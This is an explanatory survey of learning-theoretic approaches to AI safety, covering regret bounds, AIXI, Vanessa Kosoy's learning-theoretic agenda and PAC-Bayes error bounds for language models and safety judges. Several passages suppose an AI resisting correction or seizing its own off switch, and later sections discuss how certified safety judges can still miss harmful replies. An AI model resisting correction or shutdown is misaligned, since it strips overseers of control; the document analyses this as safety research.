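# Learning-theoretic approaches to AI safety: what statistical learning theory can and cannot guarantee about advanced agents

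## Background: learning, agents and regret

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a machine can learn a task and how much data it needs. Its theorems show that, under stated assumptions, a learner that has seen a given number of examples, or acted for a given number of steps, performs within a stated margin of the best possible performance. Learning-theoretic approaches to AI safety examine whether such theorems can bound the harm that an advanced AI system does in a world that neither it nor its designers fully know. The research programme most closely tied to this question is the learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018 and revised in 2023.

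### Three kinds of learning task

In classification, the learner receives a fixed set of examples, such as X-ray images with their diagnoses, and must find a rule that labels new images from the same source. If any rule might be the right one, the number of examples needed grows with the number of possible inputs (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*), and for images that number is astronomical. The theory therefore starts from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules that the designer fixes in advance. If the class holds N rules and the learner picks the one that makes the fewest errors on T examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most about √(ln N / T), up to a constant factor. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. Because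 the bound depends on the logarithm of N, going from a thousand rules to a million only doubles the data needed for the same margin. The bound is relative to the best rule in the class, so it still holds when every rule in the class is bad, and the learner will then be bad too.

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time instead of in a fixed data set. The learner must predict each answer before seeing it, and an adversary may choose the sequence. No learner can guarantee a low error count, since the adversary can make every rule fail, but a learner can guarantee to do nearly as well as the single rule that is best in hindsight. One method keeps a weight on every rule, cuts the weight of rules that err, and predicts with a rule picked at random in proportion to the weights. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, averaged over its random picks, this method makes at most √(T ln N / 2) more errors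 than the best of N rules over T rounds. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 186 extra errors on average, whatever the sequence.

The bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, is a harder variant of online learning. The learner sees only the reward of the action it took, so it must explore by sometimes trying actions that look inferior. But it does not need to plan, because its current action does not affect the choices and rewards available later, an assumption Lattimore and Szepesvári make throughout *Bandit Algorithms*.

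Reinforcement learning also drops the assumption that a learner's actions don't affect the situations it faces later. The learner therefore has to weigh immediate reward against its future position while it is still learning how the world works. An advanced agent acting in the world faces the same problem, and most of the theory relevant to AI safety is about reinforcement learning.

### Environments, policies and discounting

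An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history of actions and observations so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action after each history. At every step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing.

Rules over whole histories are too general for most proofs, so theorists usually work with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses MDPs with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, probabilities for moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state.

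To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The simplest is the sum up to a fixed time horizon of T steps. Where there is no natural last step, theorists discount instead: they pick a number γ just below 1 and count a reward that comes n steps later at γⁿ of its face value. The value of policy π in environment μ is then

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

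where E stands for the expected value and the factor (1 − γ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

A small MDP shows why planning matters. A worn machine yields a reward of 0.6 in each round it runs. Servicing it takes one round, which yields no reward, and the machine then yields 1 in every later round. Never servicing has value 0.6, while servicing at once has value (1 − γ)(γ + γ² + …) = γ. Servicing is therefore better whenever γ exceeds 0.6, but an agent that looked only at the next reward would never service the machine.

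### Regret

Regret measures the price of ignorance. It is how much less an agent earns than the best policy for the true environment would have earned. If β is the best policy for environment μ, then

Reg(π, μ) = V(β, μ) − V(π, μ).

In the machine example at γ = 0.99, the policy that never services has regret 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39. With a fixed horizon, the definition is the same, except that sums of rewards replace discounted values.

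A regret bound is a proved upper limit on this quantity. Any bounded reward gives a trivial one, since an agent that earns nothing for T rounds loses at most T. A bound becomes useful when regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. With discounting and the (1 − γ) factor, the corresponding demand is that regret itself tends to zero as γ approaches 1. An agent that meets it can fairly count as having learned its environment. (Some environments make this impossible, because they contain traps, states from which the lost long-run value can never be recovered.)

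### A worked example: two slot machines

A player has 1,000 rounds and chooses one of two slot machines in each. Both machines pay one coin or nothing, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, but the player does not know these probabilities. The best policy is to play A every round, which earns 600 coins on average. Each round on B earns 0.1 fewer coins on average, so regret is 0.1 times the expected number of rounds on B.

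A player who chooses at random spends 500 rounds on B. The regret is 500 × 0.1 = 50.

Suppose the player tries each machine 100 times, then plays whichever paid more for the remaining 800 rounds. The 100 trials of B add 10 coins to the expected regret. The rest of the regret depends on the chance that B pays more than A during the trials. Over 100 trials, A's average payout has variance 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024, and B's has variance 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √0.0049 = 0.07. B pays more if this difference falls below zero, which is 0.1/0.07 = 1.43 standard deviations below the mean. Under the bell-curve approximation, the probability of this is about 0.077. A wrong choice costs an expected 800 × 0.1 = 80 coins, so the total expected regret is 10 + 80 × 0.077, or about 16 coins.

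The same sum for other trial lengths shows what the player is trading off:

| Trials per machine | Cost of the trials | Chance of keeping B | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 24% | about 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.7% | about 16 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.7% | about 30 |

These figures use the payout probabilities, which the player doesn't know. A theorem has to cover many pairs of machines, so its bound is looser. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a general bound for the try-then-keep strategy. Adapted to payouts between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, it replaces the 0.077 with e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and yields 10 + 80 × 0.37, or about 39. The true regret is less than half of that. Loose bounds are common in this field, so the actual loss can be far below the bound.

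A rule of 100 trials doesn't suit every horizon either. Over a million rounds, the 7.7% chance of settling on B would cost about 7,700 coins, and the loss per round would never shrink. Exploration has to grow with the horizon or continue indefinitely. One algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin analyse keeps a confidence interval around each machine's average payout and always plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. A machine with few trials has a wide interval, so the algorithm is more likely to try it again. With A machines and T rounds, the regret of this method grows like √(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can beat √(AT) by more than a constant factor on every set of machines. A greedy player who tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the better average can get stuck on the wrong machine after a single unlucky pull, and its regret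 then grows in proportion to T.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Regret depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments that it considers possible and that its guarantee covers. There are two ways to turn regret across the class into one claim.

A frequentist guarantee holds in every environment in the class. If the bound is 0.05, the agent's regret is at most 0.05 whichever of these environments it is in.

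A Bayesian guarantee needs a prior, the weights the agent gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayesian regret is the regret averaged over the class using those weights. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it minimizes this average or, equivalently, maximizes expected reward under the prior.

An agent can have low Bayesian regret and still have high regret in a particular environment. Suppose machine A is known to pay one coin with probability 0.6, while the prior gives weight 0.9999 to the hypothesis that machine B pays with probability 0.5 and weight 0.0001 to the hypothesis that it pays with probability 0.9. Trying B once loses about 0.1 coins in expectation compared with playing A, and the most it could gain in expectation over 1,000 rounds is 0.0001 × 300 = 0.03 coins. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore never tries B, and its Bayesian regret is only 0.03. But if B does pay with probability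 0.9, the agent never finds out, and its regret is 300. This difference matters a good deal for safety because people live in one environment, not in an average of many.

A Bayesian regret bound implies a frequentist one, but a weaker one. Bayesian regret is an average over hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Because regret is never negative, no single hypothesis can contribute more than the whole average. Kosoy notes that with N equally weighted hypotheses, the worst-case regret is therefore at most N times the Bayesian bound. For 1,000 hypotheses and regret on a scale from 0 to 1, a Bayesian regret of 0.01 gives a worst-case limit of 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) shows that, under mild technical conditions, the best achievable worst-case regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under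 the least favourable prior. Theorists can thus prove that a good frequentist algorithm exists by finding a good Bayesian one for each prior, which is sometimes easier.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

An agent that might find itself in any environment needs a very broad prior. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed one that considers every computer program that could be producing the data and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Simpler explanations get more weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. No algorithm can compute this Solomonoff prior exactly, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that computable functions can approximate it ever more closely. In *Universal Algorithmic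 Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) combined the idea with sequential decision theory to define AIXI, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a prior of this kind over all computable environments. AIXI is also uncomputable, and serves as a theoretical ideal rather than a design. It is Bayes-optimal by construction, which means it is optimal on average over environments weighted by its prior. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to results in which a badly chosen universal prior keeps AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

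### From regret bounds to safety guarantees

Most people who prove regret bounds have uses other than safety in mind, but a regret bound is a safety guarantee to the extent that the reward expresses what people want. For example, a system that sets drug doses might earn 1 for each round in which a patient's blood pressure stays in a safe range, and 0 otherwise. If the best possible policy has value 0.99 and a theorem limits regret to 0.02, the system's value is at least 0.97, even though it started with no information about how the patient responds to the drug. This means that blood pressure stays in range at least 97% of the time in expectation, with earlier rounds counting for slightly more.

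Low regret shows only that an agent does well by the reward used to define regret. If that reward measures only blood pressure, a drug that steadies blood pressure while ruining the kidneys can earn the maximum. But the agent need not receive this reward as a signal. The reward is the standard for judging the agent's performance, and it can represent what people really want even when the agent has only indirect evidence of that, such as the choices it sees a person make. A regret bound in such a setting is harder to prove and more valuable, since an agent can satisfy it only by learning enough about the goal as well as about the world.

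## What the learning-theoretic agenda sets out to prove

The goal of the learning-theoretic agenda is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough to prove that a given AI design pursues what its users want. A regret bound measured against the right reward already has the form of such a proof. But the known bounds mostly cover small, trap-free environments where the agent observes its reward directly, and the agenda's goal is to extend them to agents acting in the real world.

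In 2018 Kosoy divided the agenda into four goals. The first was to find a performance guarantee strong and general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence. The second was to let an AI learn what people value, and the third was to protect it from hostile agents that it might simulate while reasoning. The fourth, which she gave low priority, was to find out whether an AI could improve itself very fast. Her revision, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), keeps the same general approach and puts the theory of agents ahead of any particular safety scheme.

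### The case for theory

Kosoy starts from the possibility that developers will have only one chance to get a powerful AI's goals right. An AI with the wrong goals might be able to stop people from correcting it, and its makers will have had little opportunity to test their assumptions beforehand. They can experiment on weaker systems, but without a theory it is hard to tell which findings will still hold after a change of scale, architecture or environment. Kosoy still wants as many experiments as possible as an extra layer of defence, and she thinks that theory and experiment together can support an extrapolation even when theory alone yields no numbers.

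Kosoy's model is cryptography, where a proof of security typically shows that anyone who could break the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. The experts may be wrong, so the proof doesn't guarantee security, but it replaces a long series of plausible steps, any of which might hide a mistake, with a list of assumptions that people can check. Some of these assumptions lie outside mathematics. For example, a provably secure protocol won't protect a user whose password is easy to guess. An alignment proof would likewise depend on facts about hardware, physics and human psychology. Kosoy expects people will have to estimate some of the numbers, with cautious margins, from studies of brains, evolution and weaker AI.

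The comparison is less apt for definitions. Cryptographers largely agree on what it means to break a code, but there is no agreed definition of an aligned AI and no experiment that would show which definition is right. Kosoy proposes to judge definitions roughly as scientists judge theories. She prefers simple ones that match intuition in familiar cases, then applies them to new cases to see whether the answers still seem right after some thought. A valid proof about a badly chosen definition would protect nobody, so the agenda's safety guarantees depend heavily on this rather informal test.

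*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two reasons for developing a theory of agents, even though many AI systems are not agents. The feared catastrophes come from systems that model the world and plan in it, and the remedy Kosoy hopes for is an AI that does the same on humanity's behalf. She adds a dilemma about any aspect of agency that researchers fail to understand. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, while an AI that has it for reasons nobody understands is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target. The first half of the dilemma matters only to someone who wants an AI to defend the world against other AIs, and a designer with more modest plans could accept the weaker system.

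### What the agenda assumes about intelligence and values

Kosoy defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment that one does not fully know. She conjectures that this is a natural concept, one that marks out something important in the world and is not merely a human convention, and that natural concepts tend to have useful mathematical theories. By contrast, she notes, nobody expects a tractable theory of Rococo architecture. She supports the conjecture with the record of the natural sciences and computer science, and with the parts of a theory of intelligence that already exist.

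Kosoy makes the same claim for values. We can easily imagine aliens who build an AI and worry about whether it shares their aims, which suggests that the concept of having values is not peculiar to humans, even if human values are. The concept also need not be perfectly precise. Astronomers use the sun's centre of mass without trouble, even though it has no exact location because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She expects any remaining vagueness in "human values" to be morally unimportant, but this is a hope about how the theory will turn out, and no theorem supports it yet.

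The third assumption is that an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and that the agent maximizes the expected value of this number. Theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's derive this form from a few conditions on consistent choice. Kosoy treats these theorems as evidence but puts more weight on the fields built around expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. Critics object that people have no utility function. She replies that human lapses look more like noise or limited computing power than like a different kind of preference. She accepts departures from the standard form when a concrete problem calls for one. The main example in her work is infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent judges plans by their worst case over a set of probability distributions.

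### The dispute over a simple core

The claim that intelligence has a mathematical theory is separate from the claim that a strong AI would run on simple principles. In 2018, Kosoy was less sure of the second claim, but she thought human history supported it. Readers discussed this in the comments.

Kosoy compares two extreme views of intelligence: that a single simple algorithm solves problems across a very broad domain, or that intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms, each fitted to its own problem. Evolution shaped the human brain by trial and error on a narrow set of tasks, such as finding food and escaping predators. If only specialized algorithms existed, that process should have produced a brain good at those tasks and almost nothing else. If a simple general algorithm existed, evolution would have had a fair chance of finding it because it is simple. Humans went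 on to land on the moon, which is far outside those tasks, so Kosoy concluded that the evidence favours the general algorithm.

A commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the brain looks like an enormous kludge, so human success shows what kludges can do. Kosoy answered that nobody knows how the brain works, and that it may have a simple core surrounded by a lot of inherited clutter. The commenter then proposed a middle view, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly wide range of tasks. The commenter suggested that the human body is similar, with many broadly useful features but no simple core. Kosoy disagreed about the body too, replying that a spine, jointed limbs and fingers are probably enough for nearly every manual task people can do, and that the other features are refinements.

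She conceded that the middle view was plausible and made a narrower claim instead. She argued that only a few of the innovations will matter if we consider only how an algorithm's computing time and regret grow, ignoring polynomial differences in time and logarithmic factors in regret.

The narrower claim seems right, because the moon landing is evidence only against the view that every algorithm is specialized. A stock of broadly useful tricks would also carry over from foraging to rocketry. But the narrower claim ignores polynomial differences in running time, which can separate an algorithm that takes a second from one that takes a century. A theory at this level might establish which agents can learn in principle and leave out much of what makes a real system capable.

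### Fixing the property before the algorithm

Kosoy starts by mathematically defining a property that an agent ought to have, then looks for any algorithm that provably has it. In the early stages, the algorithm serves only to show that the property is attainable, and she is willing to discard it. She also starts with strong assumptions and relaxes them one at a time. For example, her first scheme for learning from a human advisor required that the advisor's most likely action always be the best one. A later scheme required only that the advisor sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap.

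Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, calls this approach desiderata-first. He contrasts it with the approach of algorithms-first researchers, who pick a kind of algorithm that might lead to human-level AI, such as a neural network or a model of the brain, and ask how to make it safe. He notes that this difference alone is slight, because anyone who proves something useful about an algorithm can later call the result a desideratum. He sees a deeper difference in how the two groups treat the strange failures that worry safety researchers, such as an AI seizing control of its own off switch.

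Algorithms-first researchers discuss such failures one by one, whereas in Kosoy's approach a regret bound indirectly excludes them all. Suppose the best policy scores 0.99 on an objective that reflects what people want, and a theorem limits the agent's regret to 0.02. If seizing the switch would lower the expected score to 0.5, the theorem implies that the agent does not follow such a policy, even though the proof does not cover switches specifically.

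Byrnes suspects this is too easy. He imagines a type of advanced AI that loses track of its goal whenever it revises its concepts, unless its designers add a special component. Versions without the component would score badly, so no regret bound could hold for the whole type. A proof could cover only the versions with the component, and it would still have to address the failure explicitly. He also doubts that the algorithms Kosoy has in mind, which adjust the weights on a list of hypotheses, can reach human level. He thinks inventing new concepts requires a process that actively pursues and rewards promising thoughts, and that such a process can develop dangerous aims of its own.

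Kosoy answers that Bayesian agents serve as a benchmark, and that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must approach zero Bayesian regret under some natural prior. She believes this holds for deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody yet knows the prior or the rate. If she is right, the theory applies to far more than algorithms that keep explicit lists of hypotheses. But until someone identifies the prior, her claim can't provide a numerical regret bound for any existing system. It also doesn't answer Byrnes's first point, that a bound rules out a failure only once someone has proved that the algorithm satisfies the bound, and that the hard part of safety may reappear in that proof.

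### From information limits to fast algorithms

Once a property is fixed, Kosoy's work proceeds in three stages. The first is to determine what any learner could achieve with the available data, ignoring computing time. The √(AT) floor on regret with A slot machines and T rounds is a result of this kind, because no amount of computing power removes it. This stage comes first because there is no point in looking for a fast learner that meets a guarantee if a learner with unlimited computing power cannot meet it.

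The next stage requires what Kosoy calls weak feasibility, which allows computing time to grow polynomially with the number of hypotheses. This is nearly equivalent to letting it grow exponentially with the length of the correct hypothesis in bits, because there are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits. One weakly feasible method is posterior sampling with a small number of hypotheses. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then updates its beliefs.

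Strong feasibility, the last stage, requires polynomial time even for the full hypothesis space. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ hypotheses of 100 bits, a length equal to about twelve characters of plain text. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need some 40,000 years to check them all. An algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the hypothesis's length would need only about a million steps.

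In 2018 Kosoy knew of strongly feasible guarantees only in narrow settings, such as Markov decision processes with few states. Realistic models have far too many states, since even twenty objects that can each be in ten conditions give 10²⁰. A practical learner therefore has to exploit some structure, such as the fact that most objects do not affect one another. The search for a language that can express such structure and still allow fast planning is now a main part of the agenda. The UK AI Security Institute has also adopted the problem. Its *Learning Theory* cites Kosoy and calls for guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the largest present-day hardware.

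Leaving speed until last risks proving a guarantee that no fast algorithm can achieve. Kosoy partly guards against this by pursuing only schemes that look feasible if one allows for "miracles" like deep learning. Training a neural network exactly is intractable in general, yet engineers train useful ones every day. Nobody has fully explained why, so relying on similar luck elsewhere is a gamble.

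### Five problems and a plan

The 2023 revision takes AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, as its starting point and organizes the theory around its faults.

| Key problem | Where AIXI falls short |
|---|---|
| Computational resource constraints | No computer can run AIXI, and the priors that fast algorithms can handle are too poor to describe the real world. |
| Frequentist guarantees | AIXI does best on average over its prior, but may do badly in the one environment it is actually in. |
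| Value ontology | AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes, while people also care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. |
| Cartesian privilege | AIXI prefers hypotheses that give a simple account of its own inputs and outputs, whereas physicists look for simple laws of the world. |
| Descriptive agent theory | AIXI is a definition of an ideal agent, and gives no way to tell which real systems are agents or what they want. |

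Proving frequentist guarantees is the problem closest to ordinary learning theory. These guarantees are hard to prove when the environment contains traps or secrets that an agent can discover only by guessing, or when it lies outside the hypothesis class.

Kosoy's plan starts with finding fairly good solutions to all five problems. Researchers would then formalize a specific alignment scheme mathematically. Her own candidate is physicalist superimitation, in which an AI infers a user's goals and pursues them more effectively than the user could. In 2023 this scheme was an informal model inspired by mathematics. The next step is a toy model, in which alignment is provable under wildly unrealistic assumptions, perhaps including unlimited computing power. Researchers would make these assumptions more realistic until they had a semi-realistic model, which Kosoy describes as one that people could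 conceivably build if all other AI development stopped and they had a hundred years.

A real system would come only after that. At best, engineers would run an algorithm with formal guarantees and verify the production code. At worst, they would run something loosely based on the theory and argue that the differences do not matter. That argument would be informal, like the ones proofs were supposed to replace, though better informed. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but much less sure that it would arrive in time, and she wrote that most of the work still lay ahead.

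### Who works on it

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda, compared with more than a hundred on testing what AI models can do. It names Kosoy, Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) and Gergely Szücs. The recent work it lists includes a paper by Kosoy and another by Appel and Kosoy, both on online learning and decision-making, and Marcus Ogren's reworking of the theory behind physicalist superimitation. The funders include the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research.

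Kosoy and Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists the current priorities as structured hypothesis languages, interactions among several agents, and agents that learn about their own computations by running programs and observing the results. In it, Kosoy also put the past year's spending at about $400,000 and asked for donations to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

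The wider field is small too. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people at a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency in March 2026 (*Announcing*). Mainstream theorists are starting to approach some of the same questions. The workshop *Learning in an Agentic World* invites learning theorists to work on guarantees for AI agents whose decisions shape the data they later receive.

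In a later review of her 2023 text, Kosoy wrote that the agenda still had more ready-made open problems than researchers, so the number of competent researchers was the bottleneck. She has tried to increase that number by teaching. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists her as a mentor in its *Agent Foundations*, and two of her MATS scholars wrote up results on bargaining between agents and on computing time.

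### When machines can supply the proofs

AI systems that prove theorems may ease this bottleneck faster than teaching can. An agenda that fixes the property before the algorithm is well placed to benefit, since its researchers can give these systems a precise statement to prove. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

Some of Kosoy's problems are already in that form. For example, computing a Bayes-optimal policy when environments may contain traps is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that experts believe intractable. Kosoy asks whether it is harder still. Other problems have yet to be stated mathematically, such as finding a prior that is "sufficiently rich" to contain sophisticated models of the real world. Someone has to define that requirement before anyone can prove that a prior meets it.

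A conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of work. Kosoy proposed that if the same AIXI-like policy is optimal for two goals, the goals must be essentially the same. A reader noticed that the policy remains optimal if one freely alters a goal in futures that follow an action the policy never takes, so the conjecture as stated was false. An AI that is good at mathematics would probably find such a counterexample quickly. Choosing among the possible repairs is harder. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement but not that the statement was worth proving, and a repaired conjecture may be true without helping an AI infer what a person wants.

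If AI becomes better at proving theorems than at judging which ones matter for safety, people who can state the right problem will be the scarce resource. Three researchers could then direct far more mathematics than they could do themselves.

Reviewers of the 2023 text disagreed about what automated research means for the agenda. One asked who was thinking hard about what large numbers of automated researchers should work on, and suggested that Kosoy's problems might be a large part of the answer. Another admired the agenda but expected more from research programmes that rely on automation. These positions are compatible if automated researchers take up Kosoy's problems, in which case the reviewers disagree about whether those problems deserve the effort.

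AI that could prove theorems easily would also undermine one of Kosoy's precautions. She gives the theory of deep learning low priority, partly because a breakthrough there could make AI systems much more capable, and she wants those who work on it to be ready to withhold results. A fast algorithm with a strong regret bound would raise the same concern, but withholding it would achieve little once any laboratory could get the same theorem from a model.

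## Testing a trained model: what an error bound says about rare disasters

The simplest guarantee in learning theory covers a model that labels inputs and takes no actions. Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads a patient's record and flags dangerous drug doses. Its developers train it on n past cases with known correct answers. They assume that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If the model gets every training case right, a short theorem bounds how often it will err on new ones.

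### The finite-class bound

The developers pick the model from a hypothesis class H, which here contains a finite number |H| of rules for labelling cases. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule labels one random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels n independent cases correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Since the class contains at most |H| bad rules, the probability that even one of them fits all the training data is below |H|e^(−εn). This is at most δ when

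n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in the class that fits the data perfectly errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This holds however the developers searched for the rule. If no rule fits perfectly, the margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, as many as 1,000 bits can distinguish, ln|H| is 693.1. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so for ε = 0.001 the developers need 697.8/0.001, or about 698,000 training cases. With that many cases, the bound still allows 1,000 errors in a million decisions.

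Raising the confidence by cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 9,200 more cases. Lowering the error rate ε can take far more, because n grows in proportion to 1/ε. An error rate of one in a billion would take 698 billion cases.

### Testing a finished model

Developers who want to certify one finished model need far fewer cases if they test it on fresh ones. If the model fails on each case with probability p, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p above 3/n, this is below e⁻³, or about 5%. A clean run of n tests therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.001, the hospital needs 3,000 clean tests instead of 698,000 training cases.

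The rule holds only if nobody used the test cases to train or choose the model. A team that runs 1,000 versions through the same test and releases one that passes has to add ln 1,000 to the numerator, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 9.9/n.

Even testing a trained model gives too weak a bound on rare disasters. A model that passes a million tests without a failure may still fail three times in a million, so the bound allows 3,000 failures over a billion real decisions. To show that a deployment will produce less than one disaster on average, developers need about three times as many failure-free tests as the model will make decisions. Nobody can run that many tests before releasing a widely used system.

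### Bounds for large neural networks

The finite-class bound is useless for a large neural network. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of 2 to the power 128 billion networks, so ln|H| is about 89 billion. With 100,000 training cases, the formula gives an upper limit of about 890,000 on the error rate, which can never exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it holds trivially. Bounds based on classical measures of a class's flexibility, such as the VC dimension, are also vacuous for large networks because these measures grow with the number of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that these classical bounds often give error rates above 100%.

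Developers can avoid this problem by treating the rules in the class unequally. They choose a prior, with weights P(h) that sum to at most 1, and assign each rule h the share δP(h) of the total failure probability. The same derivation then gives a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. If a rule that takes ℓ bits to describe gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), as in the Solomonoff prior, this term becomes ℓ ln 2. A rule with a short description then has a good bound, however large the class is. Such bounds belong to the PAC-Bayes family, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

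The method requires extreme compression of the model. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest with nearly a billion parameters, but the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point, instead of each document. Having many more data points allowed less compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

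Those results measure how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A loss of b bits corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of 2^(−b). A bound is "non-vacuous" if it is better than the loss from picking a token at random from the vocabulary, which is a low standard. For Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, random guessing has a loss of 17.97 bits, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension* gives a bound of 13.60 bits. These correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 256,000 and 1 in 12,400. For the older GPT-2 Small, random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, and the same method gives a bound of 14.84 bits with a large calibration sample and a vacuous 20.11 bits with a small one.

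Two results from the second half of 2026 are closer to what a safety engineer would want to know. The first, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), gives a lower bound on how often a fine-tuned model answers correctly in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first train a strong model by reinforcement learning, then train a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one. The size of the original network doesn't affect the bound, because the developers fixed that network before they saw the fine-tuning data, so only the change made by fine-tuning has to be described. The guaranteed accuracy comes within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

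Their formula also shows the method's limits. For a change of 100 bits, 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence is about 6.4 percentage points below the measured one. Shrinking that gap to 0.1 points would take some 41 million prompts, and the guarantee would still allow 1,000 more errors per million than were measured.

The newest figures concern safety judges, language models that check the outputs of other models and decide whether to block them. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, shrink the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter judge to 80 bits: two bits for each of its 32 layers and 16 for a scale that all layers share. If such a judge made no mistakes on 10,000 training examples, the simple formula above would limit its error rate to about 0.6%. Real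 judges do make mistakes on their training data, so Lamb and colleagues use a more refined formula. It gives non-vacuous and often tight bounds across five judges and four benchmarks. The bounds depend more on the complexity of the fine-tuning than on the size of the judge, so parameter count was the wrong thing to measure. (Singular learning theory, a geometric account of how networks learn, also replaces it.)

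An ordinary test remains better than a PAC-Bayes bound for certifying one finished model. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out test data. However, PAC-Bayes bounds let developers use all their labelled examples for training, which matters when safety data are scarce, and they give some insight into why large networks generalize at all.

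### Why low loss does not mean low harm

A bound on prediction loss limits how badly a model predicts text, but a model can predict harmful text very well. For example, a model that accurately reproduces instructions for making a weapon has a low loss on them.

Rare failures also barely change the average loss. Suppose two models agree everywhere except in one context in a million, where the first gives the right token a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it less than one in a million. The second model's loss is about 19 bits higher in that context, which raises its average by 0.00002 bits. A guarantee of 13.60 bits can't distinguish the two models, even if that context is a request to shut down a reactor. The bounds also apply to text from a fixed source, whereas a model in use continues from its own earlier output.

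Bounds on accuracy are more relevant but have similar gaps. A program can pass every test and still delete the user's files. An agent that maximizes a learned reward model can have high regret even when the model's average error is low. A certified safety judge may also offer little protection. If 1% of the replies it checks are harmful, a judge that passes everything as safe has an error rate of 1%, so a certificate that the error rate is at most 2% doesn't rule it out. Developers can fix this by bounding the error rate on harmful replies alone, but they then need enough examples of harmful replies, including the worst kinds, which are the rarest.

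### What an average conceals

An error rate counts a fatal overdose and a needless warning as one error each. Developers can give disasters more weight, but a loss that is nearly always small and occasionally enormous takes a lot of data to estimate. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) notes that regret bounds for systems that keep learning after release hold on average, so they still allow single errors, and in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm. Even a failure rate of one in a million on ordinary inputs doesn't protect against an attacker who can search for a bad input and submit it at will.

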